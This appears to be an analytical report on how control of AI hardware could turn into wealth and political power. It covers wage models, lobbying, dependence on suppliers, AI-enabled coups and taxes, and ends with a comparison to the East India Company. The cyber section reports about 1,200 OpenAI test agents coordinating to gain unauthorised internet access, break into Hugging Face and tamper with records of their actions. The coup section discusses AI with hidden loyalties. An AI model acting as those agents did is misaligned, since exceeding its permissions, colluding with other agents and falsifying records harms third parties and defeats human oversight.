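In the formula, f is the share of tasks that only people can do, L is human labour and N is AI labour, measured in human workers. The formula applies once AI does all the other tasks. Before then, people and AI both do some of the same tasks, and output is L + N. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker. Whatever workers don't receive goes to the owners of AI hardware. The table sets human labour and today's wage at 1.

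| AI labour | Wage if a tenth of tasks need people | Workers' share of income | Wage if no task needs people | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 9 | 1 | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 100 | 31 | 55% | 1 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 86 | 93% | 1 | 0.1% |

If a tenth of tasks need people, human labour eventually becomes the bottleneck, so wages rise sharply and workers regain most of the income. If AI can do everything, workers' share of income falls towards zero, but their wage stays the same because an extra person still produces as much as before. Wages can therefore hold steady or rise while workers' share of income falls.

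Wages can fall if people and AI compete for something that nobody can make more of. Suppose output also requires land:

output = land^0.3 × (people + AI)^0.7

If total labour on the same land grows tenfold, the wage halves, since 10^−0.3 ≈ 0.5, and landowners' income rises fivefold. If the scarce input is factories instead of land, companies can build more, and wages recover as the number of factories grows.

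*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes wages as depending on a race between automation and capital accumulation. If there are always enough complex tasks left for people, wages may rise forever. If AI can eventually do every task, wages collapse, and they can start falling before then if automation outpaces capital accumulation.

The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a different conclusion about wages in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). In his model, AI can do all valuable work and workers' share of income still goes to zero, but wages don't collapse. They settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace a person. The two papers differ less than they seem, because the result depends on whether some other scarce input limits production. If one does, that computing power is worth less, so wages are lower in Restrepo's model too.

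In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel argue that inequality would grow once machines can replace workers. In the past, machines needed workers, so building more machines raised wages and limited the share of income that went to owners. Without that limit, the people who start with the most capital, or earn the highest returns on it, would keep getting richer relative to everyone else. They recommend steeply progressive taxes on capital.

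One objection is that people may always prefer to get some services, such as teaching, care or live music, from other people. Only people could do these tasks, however capable AI became. In the production function, even a small f eventually makes human labour valuable again, but only if AI can't provide a substitute that customers accept. Another objection is that ownership could spread. If pension funds and governments held most of the shares in AI hardware, a low share for workers wouldn't mean that a few people received the rest.

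Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue in *Steering Technological Progress* (2026) that governments can also influence which technologies companies develop, and should favour those that make workers more valuable. That would be easier before hardware owners gained much political influence.

Nvidia's profits don't show that this shift has begun, because chips are scarce today and their makers would earn a lot even if AI replaced no workers.

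### Money in elections and lobbying

AI companies, executives and investors already fund groups that campaign in American elections. Leading the Future, a campaign organisation that favours light regulation, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million, less than three hours of revenue at its third-quarter pace, to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

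Campaign spending has diminishing returns, because once most voters have seen an advertisement, showing it again changes few minds. Michael Bloomberg spent about $1 billion of his own money on his campaign for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020 and won only American Samoa.

Lobbying probably yields more on issues that few people follow. An obscure rule on power connections or chip exports can be worth billions to one company and almost nothing to any single voter. The company then only has to persuade a few officials, not win an election. Chan and colleagues worry that actors with privileged access to the best AI could use it for this kind of targeted persuasion. If that worked, they could turn hardware into influence without needing much money in between.

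### Governments that need a few suppliers

A government that relies on a company's AI for intelligence, administration or defence may hesitate to act against that company. The company can set conditions, and replacing it takes time.

Anthropic tested this kind of influence in early 2026 by refusing to let the American military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In the resulting clash, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). OpenAI soon made its own agreement to supply the military. Anthropic's legal fight with the Pentagon was still going on in October (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

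Anthropic was able to refuse, but it couldn't impose its conditions on the Pentagon, which had another supplier. If Anthropic had been the only developer with a good enough model, the Pentagon might have had to accept those conditions. A supplier's political influence therefore depends, like its profit, on how scarce its product is.

Dependence can also give the government more power. A government that controls contracts, export licences and safety rules can reward an obedient company and hold back the others. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed controls on AI research could let a government slow down every developer except the one it favours.

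### When rulers and employers need fewer people

Workers can strike, taxpayers can refuse to pay, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. These threats matter because employers and rulers need these people's cooperation. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI with oil. A state that lives on oil revenue has less reason to invest in its citizens or listen to them, and the same might be true of a state that lived on AI revenue.

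In the production function, workers' bargaining power depends on whether some tasks still need people. With 100 units of AI labour for each unit of human labour, a general strike would stop all output if a tenth of the tasks needed people, but would reduce it by only 1 percent if none did. The need for people in some tasks also keeps wages high.

A ruler could escape this check without automating the whole economy. AI that replaced police, soldiers and officials might be enough to break a strike by everyone else. Chan and colleagues similarly warn that automating key state functions could reduce how much human support someone needs to seize or consolidate power.

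This channel is still mostly a forecast. Anthropic had 5,300 employees in September, which is few for a company that sold $17 billion of services in a quarter, but it depends heavily on the people who work for its suppliers and customers.

The comparison with oil also has limits. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. States with strong courts, parliaments and unions might use AI revenue much as Norway has used its oil revenue, especially if they set the rules before AI makes them less dependent on their citizens.

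### Cyber and military superiority

A state could use AI to gain influence directly by force. Chan and colleagues write that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, perhaps first in cyberspace. That would take chips to train the AI and to run thousands of copies of it.

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete hacking tests separately coordinated over a makeshift message board. They gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions.

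The incident shows that large numbers of agents can attack a real company together, but not that they could defeat a well-defended state. OpenAI also hadn't ordered the attack, so owning the hardware didn't give it full control over what its agents did. An actor that can't control its AI may create a dangerous force without gaining power.

Better AI can help defenders as well as attackers. Chan and colleagues note that progress in areas where defence has the advantage could make the world more stable. In cyberspace, attack and defence might speed up together because both sides can use AI. A lead in AI gives less power there if the leader's targets can buy nearly the same systems.

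### Seizing power with AI's help

The four channels can combine within one country. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson and two colleagues examine the extreme case, in which someone uses AI to seize power illegally. Anyone attempting this has always needed many people to cooperate, any of whom can refuse or warn others, but AI could take their place.

The study identifies three conditions that would make this more likely. AI systems might be loyal to one leader instead of to the law or an institution. They might have hidden loyalties. Or a small group from a government, an army or an AI company might have exclusive access to abilities that its opponents lack. Of the three, control of hardware contributes most to exclusive access, since others can't run a comparable system without enough chips, even if they know how to build one.

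A coup would still not be easy, because the plotters would need physical control of buildings, weapons and communications, and people would have to accept their orders afterwards. But if the plotters need only a few people to cooperate, fewer people have the chance to refuse.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments publish information about how their own AI systems should behave, buy AI tools that help the branches of government check one another, and require AI systems to follow the law. Citizens and civil society would also need AI good enough to detect and contest abuses. These measures make exclusive access harder, but legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up.

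Checks inside companies matter too. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and, with the employees' support, can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is supposed to keep the company to its public mission. The seven co-founders own only about 10 percent of the company, so their control doesn't depend on majority ownership, and selling most of the company's shares to the public wouldn't end it. Their need for the employees' support is a real check on them as long as the company needs employees.

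### What can weaken the loop

The public and other companies can interfere at every step between hardware and power.

| Counterforce | Step it weakens | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing building permits or grid connections | From money to hardware | Developers can build elsewhere |
| Investors withholding money | From money to hardware | Smaller companies may suffer more than the leader |
| Rules on training and automated research | From hardware to capability | A government may spare its favourite |
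| Competition between developers | From capability to income | It fails if one developer gets far ahead |
| Limits on donations and lobbying | From capability to influence | They don't stop dependence on suppliers |
| Taxes that rise with wealth | From income to more hardware | Owners may move their capital abroad |
| Nationalisation | None | The government gets the hardware |

Local opposition has stopped some projects. In December 2025 the city council of Chandler, Arizona, unanimously rejected a data centre that the former senator Kyrsten Sinema had lobbied for. Tucson's council had rejected another, Project Blue, that August, but its developer kept pursuing it outside the city. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes such disputes as a test of democratic accountability.

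These refusals haven't kept the industry's spending from growing, so they probably delay the leaders more than they stop them. Delay still hurts them, because chips that arrive late make up a smaller share of a fast-growing total.

Investors can check a company's power faster than any council can. In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. After a briefing on its finances and a 6.4 percent fall in technology shares on 5 November, they were discussing $1.2–1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers. The company still raised more than any other in a first sale of shares, so this check is weak for now.

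A flat tax on reinvestment would slow the leader's growth but would not reduce how far it pulls away from its follower. In the growth law dx/dt = k × x^p, a 30 percent tax on everything companies reinvest reduces k by 30 percent and leaves p unchanged. In the earlier example with p = 1.5, the leader would reach infinity at time 2.02 instead of 1.41.

To stop a lead from growing, the tax rate has to rise with income. Suppose a full round of the loop has an elasticity of 1.25, so that a 1 percent lead grows to about 1.25 percent. If income after tax rises by only 0.7 percent for each 1 percent before tax, the elasticity falls to 1.25 × 0.7 = 0.875, and the lead shrinks. An ordinary tax on profits would do much less, because rented computing power counts as a cost, and a developer that spends everything it earns on compute and research has hardly any profit to tax.

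Competition already limits AI companies' wealth and political power somewhat. OpenAI's price cuts and new models reduced Anthropic's growth, and the two companies fund opposing political sides. But rivals don't check each other where their interests agree. All of them would benefit from cheaper electricity and faster permits, and none would welcome a steep tax on chips.

Voluntary restraint is weaker still. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to slow down. According to Mowshowitz, the company will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but won't slow down unless its rivals do.

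### The company that ruled India

The East India Company is the best-known case of a trading business that came to rule territory. English merchants founded it in 1600 with a royal monopoly on trade with Asia. In 1757 its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. The taxes paid for more soldiers, who conquered more land, which brought more taxes. By the early nineteenth century the company had around 200,000 soldiers.

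This loop resembled the one from hardware to income and back, but the income came from force instead of sales. The company could do this because the Mughal Empire was breaking up and no neighbouring state was strong enough to stop it. An AI company today would find it much harder to take over tax collection because its data centres are in countries with working governments and armies. It would have a better chance in a weak state that depended on its services, or with the help of its own government.

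The British state gradually absorbed the company. In 1772 the company was close to bankruptcy and asked for a loan. Parliament used the opportunity to regulate the company's rule, passing the first law to do so in 1773, and in 1784 it gave a government board control over the company's political affairs. The company lost its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and had to stop trading altogether after 1833. The Crown took over its territory and army in 1858, after a large rebellion.

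Many members of Parliament owned shares in the East India Company, which helped it resist reform. But the company needed a British charter and the navy's protection, so it couldn't avoid Parliament's control forever. American AI companies similarly depend on their government's courts, power grids and export policy. However, Parliament took 85 years to get from its first law regulating the company to taking it over, and a government facing an intelligence explosion might have only months.

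The takeover also did little for the people the company had ruled. They exchanged one foreign ruler for another and did not gain independence until 1947. Nationalising an AI company would likewise pass its chips and models intact to the government, and citizens would then need courts, elections and rival powers strong enough to restrain that government.
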